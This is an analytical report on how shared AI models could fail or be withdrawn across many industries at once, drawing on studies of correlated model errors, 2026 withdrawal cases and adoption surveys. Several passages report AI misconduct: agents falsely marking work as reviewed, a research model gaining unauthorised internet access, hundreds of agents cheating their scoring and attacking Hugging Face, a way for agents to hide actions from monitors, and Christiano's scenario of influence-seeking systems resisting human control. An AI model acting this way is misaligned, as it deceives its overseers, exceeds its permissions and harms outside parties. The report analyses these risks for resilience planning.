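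These results conflict less than they seem to. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, and used seven in this test, so at most three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. That gave them little chance of detecting an effect as small as those reported by Chen and by Kim and colleagues. Ross and colleagues' finding about capability also calls for caution, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, and one unusual model could affect all six. All three papers find that models from different companies have a good deal in common and that changing provider removes only a small part of the similarity, which matters more to a firm choosing a backup than the differences between the papers.

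Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13.5 percentage points more often, a much larger effect than coming from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, the increase was about 5 points. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*.

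Part of this may be a side effect of the measurement. Accurate models get the straightforward questions right, so the questions that two of them both get wrong are mostly ones with a misleading option or a wrong answer key. Models would give the same wrong answer more often on such questions even if they had nothing else in common. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs by which tests they failed, adjusting for how many, and found instead that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Ross and colleagues' result avoids the measurement problem because their trading decisions had no answer key, but it rests on seven models. So it is too early to say that better models will always fail more alike.

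Similarity in writing may be a better guide to which models share mistakes than the company's name or the model's accuracy. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by compressing models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing both together takes little more space than compressing one alone. They then looked at the same models' mistakes on separate tests. Pairs whose writing had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity in meaning. After correction for chance, the least similar pairs still had about half as much shared error as the most similar. The relationship was fairly weak, and it doesn't show that changing how models write would change which mistakes they share.

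Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models trained on the outputs of a common model can also come to share its weaknesses. Rival companies also train their models on much of the same public text, most of it written by people. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT existed followed a pattern across subjects similar to that of AI models' errors. The comparison covers only five subject areas, so the similarity could be a coincidence. If it is real, staff who take over from an AI system may repeat some of its mistakes.

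### From test questions to work in different industries

Researchers measure error correlations by giving every model the same questions. The results therefore describe two hospitals better than they describe a hospital and a bank, which ask different questions. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested sixteen models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams and found consistent patterns of strength and weakness across them. A hospital that changes models may therefore keep some of its problems. But a shared gap in medical knowledge does not affect a bank. For a hospital and a bank to both fail, the models would need a more general flaw, such as accepting forged documents or acting on false reports.

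Tests also measure steady errors, but a joint failure has to be more sudden to stop an industry. If a model gives wrong answers to 5% of a hospital's questions, it was probably doing so last month, and the hospital may already have staff who catch many of the errors. The danger is a change, such as a new type of forgery, that turns a harmless weakness into a damaging one everywhere. In reliability engineers' terms, error correlations are evidence of a coupling factor, but they are little help in predicting how often a root cause will trigger failures through it.

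The evidence from commercial products is older. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes how Connor Toups and colleagues studied nine text, image and speech systems sold by companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft between 2020 and 2022. Across 11 datasets, competing systems were all right or all wrong more often than in the researchers' baseline. When one product improved, most of the benefit went to people its rivals already served well. The researchers did not know what data the companies had trained the systems on or who was using them, so they could not estimate the harm.

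They also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. For darker skin, the models were all correct or all incorrect more often than the baseline, and for lighter skin slightly less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. Two doctors are a very small sample, but the result suggests that people working without AI can be a more independent backup than another model, at least for some mistakes. It therefore matters more whether such people will still be available.

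Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment comes closer to ordinary office work. It measured a model's error as the difference between its rating of an applicant and the researchers' own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. As with Spiro's forecasts, however, both models' errors depend on the same human rating. If the human was too harsh on an applicant, two models that judged the applicant correctly would both appear too generous.

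A more direct test would use real tasks from several industries. Researchers could give AI products already used in hospitals, banks and public offices the same new problem, such as an unfamiliar type of forged certificate, and record which products fail and how long their users take to notice. They could then repeat the test with each product running on its backup model. If the backups also accepted the forgery, the three industries would share a weakness that switching to the backups would not remove, and the only remaining protection would be the staff who normally check documents by hand.

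## When a shared model has to be withdrawn

A shared model is withdrawn when a provider, a government or the users themselves decide to stop its use even though it still runs. The withdrawal lasts until someone decides that the model is safe again or that a dispute is over, which can take months, whereas engineers usually repair an outage within hours. A withdrawal could therefore do much more harm than a short outage to an industry that no longer has people who can do the work by hand.

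### Every copy has the same weights

A model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. If a hospital and a bank both use model M, their copies have identical weights, even if they run on machines a thousand miles apart. Any tendency the weights give the model to act in a certain way under certain conditions is therefore present in every copy.

Suppose a hospital discovers that its AI agent, which runs on M, sometimes marks test results as reviewed when no doctor has seen them, because this lets it finish its list. If a clerk had done this, the hospital would suspend the clerk, and a bank would learn nothing about its own clerks. But if the bank's agent also runs on M, it probably has the same tendency and may be marking loan checks as complete when nobody has done them.

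The bank can't be certain that the fault will affect its own agent, which has different instructions, tools and data that may never bring it out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that changing an agent's prompt or adding a tool effectively produces a different agent to test. The hospital's tests therefore can't show whether the bank's agent is affected, and the bank's own tests may miss a rare fault. If its agent misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

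Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove shared faults either, as the hiring experiment by Krishnan and colleagues suggests. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraud-detection system with five agents, all fine-tuned from one model. All five miss a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors notice it.

Once the hospital's discovery is public, every other user of M has to choose between running a model with a known fault and stopping work. Both options get worse the longer it takes to replace M. Suppose ten industries use M, and each independently meets the conditions that trigger the fault about once in 1,000 days. One has just hit the fault. If the other nine keep using M and can replace it in a week, there is only a 6% chance that any of them will hit the fault before then. If replacing M takes a year, two or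 three of them probably will. They could avoid this by stopping immediately, but then all nine would be without M for a year. If people can trigger the fault on purpose, for example with forged documents, publicity makes keeping M riskier than in this example.

### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how society might reach a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many AI systems fail together. Training selects whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, since good performance earns it more responsibility, so training may produce such systems without anyone intending it. They stay useful and well behaved for as long as this is the best way to gain influence, while people hand over more of their work to AI. Once society could no longer recover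 from a correlated failure, the influence-seeking systems may have more to gain from a breakdown than from continuing to behave well.

Christiano thought the breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would malfunction in response. Conditions would then become even less like those the other systems were trained on, so more of them would fail, and frightened people would add to the disorder. He doubted that people without AI's help could withstand such a breakdown unless they had already made a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on it.

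He was writing about many different systems, and his argument doesn't need them to share a model. If they did, the breakdown could be faster, because copies with the same disposition could all react to the original shock at once, whereas different systems fail one after another as each failure disturbs the next system.

The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should want to prevent one, but they might still cause one if they expected people to take back control otherwise. Nobody knows how often training would produce such systems. Christiano said in 2019 that he did not know, and in the discussion under his post he wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

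Ordinary systems can also fail in unfamiliar conditions and disrupt others, so the cascade does not depend on influence-seeking. The main difference is that people can switch ordinary systems off, if they can manage without them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people who had delegated most of their work to AI might be unable to reverse the change: they would have no other options, and the AI systems could stop them. The first reason applies to any model that people cannot work without, even an obedient one.

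### Three cases from 2026

Companies and governments have already withdrawn models, or tried to, for reasons much less dramatic than Christiano's.

| Case | Reason | Length | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US export-control order | About 18 days | All users of both models, though some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet without permission | 11 days | OpenAI's own staff; apparently no customers |
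| OpenAI's models in Cursor, planned for November | Distrust of Cursor's new owner | None, as OpenAI reversed the plan | Nobody |

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a few cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. In its first statement, quoted the next day by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and complained that it gave no details of the security concern.

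The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

This was a mild test of a withdrawal's effects. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around it, and all of Anthropic's other models kept running. The repair was also fairly simple. Anthropic trained a better classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It did not have to change the model's weights. A fault in the weights could take longer to correct, and each industry might want to test the corrected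 model on its own work before using it again.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company's internal use of the models resumed the same day. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the security changes applied to research environments, which are separate from the ones customers use. None of the three articles mentions customers losing access, so the pause probably did not affect them.

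The incident also shows that stopping a model can take longer than expected. Exame reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an automatic stop did not work as OpenAI had expected, which caused confusion, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours. This was a single run on OpenAI's own systems, and stopping a model in thousands of firms would involve many more people and machines. However, a provider that hosts the model can refuse all requests centrally, as Anthropic did in June.

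The third case was a commercial dispute. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor in August, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to it. In OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and proposed 12 November as the last day. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. Users could also have kept access by paying OpenAI directly or going through another cloud company, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. In the end, OpenAI extended the deadline and signed a new agreement, which it announced on 2 December, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. (Grok Build is Cursor's new name.)

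European Union law allows a much wider withdrawal. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requests with fines. If the Commission had a widely used model withdrawn, industries in all 27 member states could lose it at the same time, while firms elsewhere might keep it and be able to help.

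### Seven hundred agents

If every copy of a model has the same disposition, many copies should go wrong when they meet the same conditions. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers limited evidence that AI agents can fail in this way. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

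OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to use a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part to help the others.

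Several things besides shared weights could have produced this striking agreement. The agents were taking the same test and had the same reason to cheat. They also encouraged one another and gave each other work. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The participants were also not all copies of one model. The figures cover only agents that used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 3.5% of them joined the attack, though the others may never have found the board or never have had an impossible task.

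Reid and colleagues separate two effects that are mixed together in the incident. In conformity bias, agents lead one another into a mistake through the messages they exchange. In what they call monoculture collapse, agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistake without communicating. The second is more relevant to a hospital and a bank, whose agents have different tasks and normally can't exchange messages. To measure it, researchers could put many copies of a model in the same tempting situation, unable to communicate, and count how many misbehave. They could then vary the task to see whether copies respond the same way when doing hospital work as when doing bank work.

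### Whether one failure would warn the others

A fault might appear in one industry early enough for the others to prepare. Donald Hobson made a similar argument in a comment on Christiano's post. He expected that, with many AI systems in use, the failures of some would reveal how others could fail. After several serious failures, people would become more cautious, and they could switch the systems off.

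Events in 2026 give this some support. The Straits Times reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity more broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The September incident, which did much less damage, led to an 11-day pause.

But a warning helps only if it arrives early enough to act on. In the example of ten industries, the gap between the first problem and the second averages 111 days, which is enough time to replace M if that takes a week but not if it takes a year. There may also be no gap. If M accepts forged copies of a new national identity card, hospitals, banks and public offices could all start accepting forgeries in the week the government introduces the card.

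People may also fail to recognise an early sign. A hospital that finds a few false entries may correct them, give its agent a stricter instruction and tell nobody. Christiano worried that if people became good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would convince them to take the larger danger seriously. Some signs may not be visible at all. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the patches.

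Even a visible warning can be hard to interpret. The US government considered Amazon's report about Fable 5 serious enough to suspend the model. Anthropic concluded that the report showed only routine defensive security work, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It noted that the industry has no agreed scale for how serious such a bypass is. It proposed judging each one by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. These criteria measure the danger of leaving a model running, but a government deciding whether to withdraw one would also need to know which hospitals and banks would have to stop work.

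### Going back to an older model

When a new version of a program has a fault, the usual remedy is to go back to the previous one. Fable 5's users could do this in June because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic has since made the switch to Opus 4.8 automatic when the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.

This works only while the older model is still available. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5 and o3 from its service for developers on that date, after six months' notice. Requests for them will then return an error, and versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working the same day. GPT-5 will be only 16 months old. Several later models, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, have no shutdown date yet, so OpenAI's customers could still switch to another model if the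 fault were only in the newest one. They would have fewer choices if the fault were also in models released over the previous year or more. Google will instead redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A firm that had deliberately stayed with the old model would be switched to the new one unless it changed its software.

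The older model may also have the same fault. When Anthropic tested other models on the weaknesses in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find all of them. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic used this to argue that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual. But if the behaviour had been dangerous, moving users to Opus 4.8 or to OpenAI would not have removed the danger. Rival models also make many of the same mistakes on tests, so a fault that leads to a withdrawal may well affect other providers' models too.

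Dung and Mai (2025) argue that defence in depth, the practice of using several safety techniques so that one can fail without disaster, depends on how correlated the techniques' failures are. If a provider used the same safety training for its old and new models, the old model may be a poor backup if that training fails.

Finally, the work may have come to need more than the older model can handle. GPT-5 could take in at most 272,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, while OpenAI's suggested replacements for it can take in about 1.05 million. Suppose a hospital starts giving its agent each patient's entire record, and the longest records run to 600,000 tokens. If the hospital had to go back to a model with GPT-5's limit, it would have to split those records and check that the agent still noticed connections between the parts. That might take a few weeks, during which the newer model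 would already be unavailable.

### Withdrawing a model in stages

Providers already withdraw models gradually, and their customers usually cope. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5. It offered Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed, and the two sides reached an agreement before anyone lost access. These are good precedents for a dispute or a planned retirement, in which the old model remains safe to use until the last day. People have less time when a model is dangerous or when an order takes effect immediately, as the one against Fable 5 did.

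A staged withdrawal also requires the provider to know which customers to cut off last. In June, Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreign nationals, an easier task than identifying which work cannot be interrupted. A hospital may use the same account to draft newsletters and check prescriptions. If the provider sells its model through software firms, it may not know that the hospital uses it. A cement wholesaler that seems unimportant may supply every building site in the region.

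Staging the withdrawal, where possible, reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the earlier example, two or three of the nine remaining industries would probably have the problem if all of them kept M for a year. If they gave it up one at a time, at even intervals over that year, the expected number would fall to about one and a half. The larger benefit is that the nine would not all be rebuilding at once. The first to leave could lend staff and procedures to those still waiting, if they had found a way to work without M.

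## Does uneven adoption leave industries that can still work unaided?

If every leading AI model became unavailable tomorrow, most industries could probably keep working. Many firms that use AI began recently and use it for only a few tasks, and very few have cut staff because of it. It is more doubtful that industries using little AI could help the others recover. A builder might hardly notice the failure but still be unable to read a medical scan or assess a loan. A hospital or bank would get more help from people who still do its kind of work without AI, many of whom it already employs.

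### Three tests for a reserve

To count as a reserve, an industry, firm or region has to pass three tests:

1. Its people can still do the work without the failed system.
2. Its suppliers do not rely on that system.
3. It has capacity and skills that others can use.

Suppose a hospital loses model M and asks its neighbours for help. One clinic has lost M too, and only two of its clerks remember how to process patients' records by hand. Another clinic uses no AI, but the laboratory that tests its samples uses M to schedule every collection, so no results arrive. A third clinic is working normally, but its beds are full. A building firm has forty idle workers, but none of them can nurse. The third clinic can look after its own patients, but none of the four can help the hospital.

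Adoption surveys give some information about whether people could work without AI, very little about suppliers and none about spare capacity.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any part of their work in the previous two weeks. In the survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figures by firm size below come from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and those for May come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

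| American firms | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.6% | 21 September to 4 October 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | 21 September to 4 October 2026 |
| 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
| 100–249 employees | 33.5% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
| 50–99 employees | 27.9% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
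| 20–49 employees | 23.8% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
| All | 19.8% | To 3 May 2026 |
| Information | 39.7% | To 3 May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | To 3 May 2026 |
| Retail | About 14% | To 3 May 2026 |

In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the national statistics office. The share was 33% among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 73% among those with 250 or more. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the EU figure at 20% in 2025. National figures that year ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

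The German and American totals are not comparable, because most American firms have fewer than five employees and the German survey leaves out firms that small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the businesses that received the American survey's detailed AI questions last winter replied. That survey also covers neither farms nor public offices, and an economy in trouble would rely heavily on both.

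AI adoption is uneven. Large firms are well ahead, as are industries that work mainly with information. Health care, which other industries can hardly replace, has an adoption rate slightly above the American average.

### Why a share of firms is not a share of output

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the employees, according to figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Allen, 2026). Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and have 26.6% of the employees. A survey that counted firms would therefore put adoption below 1% if only the firms with at least 250 employees used AI, even though more than half of employees would work for a firm that used it. If only the firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI, the survey would put adoption at 95%, although those firms have about a quarter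 of the employees.

Weighting each firm by its number of employees corrects for this. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, this weighting raises adoption in the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the employment-weighted figure was 78%. Allen thinks the largest differences between surveys come mainly from whom they sample and whether they count firms or workers. But the 32% and 78% figures are both weighted by employment and cover almost the same months, so much of the gap between them must have other causes. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census may mention only substantial uses of AI, and that executives may feel pressure to say they use it.

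The executives' figure drops to 54% for large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT and Claude. The remaining firms may use other types of AI, such as a fraud detector trained on a bank's own records, which would keep running if a provider withdrew its foundation model. In a separate survey of workers, 41% said they used generative AI at work, and 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

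The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, over twice the share in the Census survey. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers are probably not typical of all firms.

Even an accurate count of a firm's employees does not measure its output, and neither employment nor output shows how much other work depends on the firm. A company that processes card payments may employ a few hundred people, yet thousands of shops stop selling when it fails.

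### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The share of machines that fail can greatly understate the disruption, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update showed in July 2024, though it was not a failure of AI. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines nevertheless cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and government agencies were also disrupted. Microsoft attributes the wide impact to CrowdStrike's use by many organisations that run critical services.

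More than 99% of Windows machines still worked during the CrowdStrike outage, but hardly any of them could replace the ones that failed. A family's laptop could not check passengers in for a flight, because it had neither the airline's software nor its records. The passengers could not fly, even though they depended on CrowdStrike only indirectly.

The most useful help came from people with closely related skills. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to work directly with customers, published instructions for manual repairs, and worked with Google and Amazon on faster repairs. All three companies could spare specialists who understood the broken machines. An industry that uses few computers would have been unharmed, but its workers would have lacked the skills to help.

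Airlines had largely recovered from the CrowdStrike outage by the Saturday, a day after the worst disruption, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024). TechTarget reported that some effects continued into the following week.

The comparison with CrowdStrike makes an AI failure look somewhat worse than it would be today. CrowdStrike's update stopped the whole computer, so a clerk could not open a patient's record. If a foundation model failed, the clerk could still open the record but would have to read it without a summary. This difference will shrink if AI agents take over more of the steps between the record and the decision.

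### Using AI and depending on it

A firm depends on an AI system if its work would stop, or get much worse, without it. A firm can use AI every day without being dependent in this sense. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so both shares may be too high for small firms in general, and the gap between them is more informative than either share alone.

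Other evidence also suggests that most use is shallow. Among AI-using firms in the Census data, 57% used AI in at most three business functions, such as marketing or accounting, and 66% used it only to assist people with tasks. In surveys of German workplaces by Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), the share using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, mostly through freely available tools.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) presents AI as important to how small firms operate. In its survey, 78% of small firms that used AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber is a business lobby that opposes some regulation of AI, so it has a reason to emphasise such answers. Even if the answers are accurate, slower growth would not mean that these firms had stopped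 working.

Some firms may depend on AI more than their survey answers imply. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 54% of the AI users in Goldman Sachs's survey used AI features inside ordinary software such as the accounting program QuickBooks. An owner who never opens a chatbot may not think of this as using AI. In the Census data, employees also sometimes use AI for their tasks at firms that have not adopted it in any business function. In each case, the firm depends directly on AI if the work could not continue without it, whether or not the manager knows.

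### Dependence through suppliers

Indirect dependence is harder to find, because a firm can depend on other firms' AI while having none of its own to report. So far, the work that delivers physical goods seems fairly safe. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses using AI were least likely to use it for distribution, production and sourcing. A recent European survey of small and medium-sized companies found more use in this kind of work. Of those that used AI or other automated management systems, 30% used them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. But the companies described only 2% of their decisions as fully automated, so a person who could take over was usually involved.

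A low rate of dependence among suppliers can still add up to a high risk for their customer. Imagine a builder who uses no AI and needs every one of ten suppliers to finish a house. If each supplier has a 5% chance of being unable to deliver without AI, and their chances are independent, the builder will be short of something with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

With 32 such suppliers, the probability is 0.81. These figures are invented, and they leave out most of what builders do when a delivery fails. A builder can buy cement elsewhere, use stock from the yard or work on another part of the house. The chance that work stops therefore depends on how many suppliers have no substitute and how long the builder can wait for them.

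Some services have almost no substitute. A builder with plenty of cement still needs a bank to pay wages and a public office to approve the plans, and a failure of the shared models might stop both.

### An example with ten industries

The effect of suppliers on the whole economy is easier to see in an example. All its numbers are invented. Each of ten industries has a 0.3 chance of losing, for its own reasons, the ability to work without AI. One industry's experienced staff may have retired, for instance, while another has thrown away its paper forms. If these losses are independent, the chance that all ten industries have lost the ability is 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times:

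0.3¹⁰ = 0.000006.

Now add a common event, such as the withdrawal of the shared models, which has a probability of 0.02 and disables every industry that depends on them. If all ten do, they are all lost whenever the event happens. If it does not happen, which has a probability of 0.98, they are all lost only by the earlier coincidence:

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.02.

The common event makes the loss of all ten more than 3,000 times as likely and accounts for almost all of the risk.

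Next, let two of the industries use no AI and have no suppliers that need it. The common event disables the other eight. For all ten to be lost, these two must also have lost the ability to work for their own reasons, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09:

0.02 × 0.09 + 0.98 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.0018.

So two independent industries reduce the risk to about one-eleventh of what it was.

Finally, suppose the two still use no AI, but when the common event happens, each has a separate 0.8 chance of being stopped through its suppliers. To keep working, an industry must avoid both its own problems (probability 0.7) and the supply problem (probability 0.2). Its chance of doing so is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, which leaves a 0.86 chance that it is lost. The chance that both are lost is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74:

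0.02 × 0.74 + 0.98 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.015.

| Situation | Chance that all ten are lost |
|---|---|
| No common event | 0.000006 |
| Common event, all ten depend on the models | 0.02 |
| Common event, two do not depend on them at all | 0.0018 |
| Common event, two depend on them only through suppliers | 0.015 |

An adoption survey would give the same answers for the last two rows, because both have two industries that use no AI, but the risk is eight times as high in one row as in the other. If the chance of being stopped through suppliers were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the result would fall from 0.015 to 0.0039. If the chance stayed at 0.8 but one wholesaler supplied both industries, so that its failure stopped them together, the result would rise slightly, to 0.016.

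The example may be too optimistic because it treats the industries' own losses as independent. Cheap, capable AI gives every industry the same reason to stop training people in the old methods. Suppose adoption is equally likely to be slow, giving each industry a 0.1 chance of losing the ability to work unaided, or fast, giving each a 0.5 chance. The average is still 0.3, but the industries now tend to lose the ability in the same future. Without the common event, this raises the chance that all ten lose it from 0.000006 to 0.0005. With the common event and two industries that do not depend on the models at all, the chance rises from 0.0018 to about 0.0031.

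Losing all ten industries is also an extreme standard. After the common event, at least one of the two industries without AI would still be working 91% of the time if their suppliers were safe, but only 26% of the time if each had the 0.8 chance of being stopped by supplier failures. The surviving industry might also be unable to do the work of those that stopped, since the builder's forty workers, for example, cannot nurse.

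### Whether people keep the skill

People who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to point out possible growths at the end of 2021. After that, the doctors had AI assistance on randomly chosen days.

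The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had experience of more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

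But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired doctors may have missed more. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Such AI usually helps doctors find more, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

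Even if lost skill caused the whole fall, the doctors would still have found adenomas about four-fifths as often as before. A hospital that lost its AI would be far better off with them than with nobody. Missing that fifth of cases would do little harm over an afternoon but serious harm over a year. The study covers only three months of exposure and cannot show whether the decline stops there or continues for years. A stronger study would randomly choose which doctors got AI, then have all of them work without it for a few weeks.

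New staff may be a greater problem than experienced staff who are out of practice. Suppose 8% of an office's staff leave each year, and all their replacements learn the job with AI. Even if nobody forgot anything, 66% of the staff would have learned to do the job without AI after five years, and 43% after ten. The number of employees could stay the same throughout.

### The best case for reserves

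Most of the reserve capacity to work without AI is inside the firms that use it, and this is the strongest argument for relying on such reserves. If a bank uses AI for marketing but still has people assess its loans, a failure stops only the marketing. The loan officers can carry on, and some of the marketing staff could help them with simple tasks. A survey that counts the whole bank as an AI user does not show this capacity.

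Most of the staff are still there, too. Only 2% of American firms in the Census data reported that AI had reduced employment. More than 90% of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said it had no effect on their employment between 2023 and 2025, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a report on a survey published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research. But a stable workforce can become too small to manage without AI. If 100 clerks handled 1,000 cases a day before AI and 1,500 with it, they will be able to handle only two-thirds of their cases when it fails.

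How much each firm depends on AI can matter more than how many firms use it. Suppose a city has ten equal hospitals, again with invented numbers. Seven use AI, and each would lose 20% of its capacity without it. The other three could work 10% above their normal level for a while. If the AI failed, the city would lose the capacity of 1.4 hospitals, and the other three could replace 0.3, or about a fifth of the loss. If the seven relied on AI less and would lose only 5% each, the total loss would be 0.35 of a hospital, and the same three could cover most of it.

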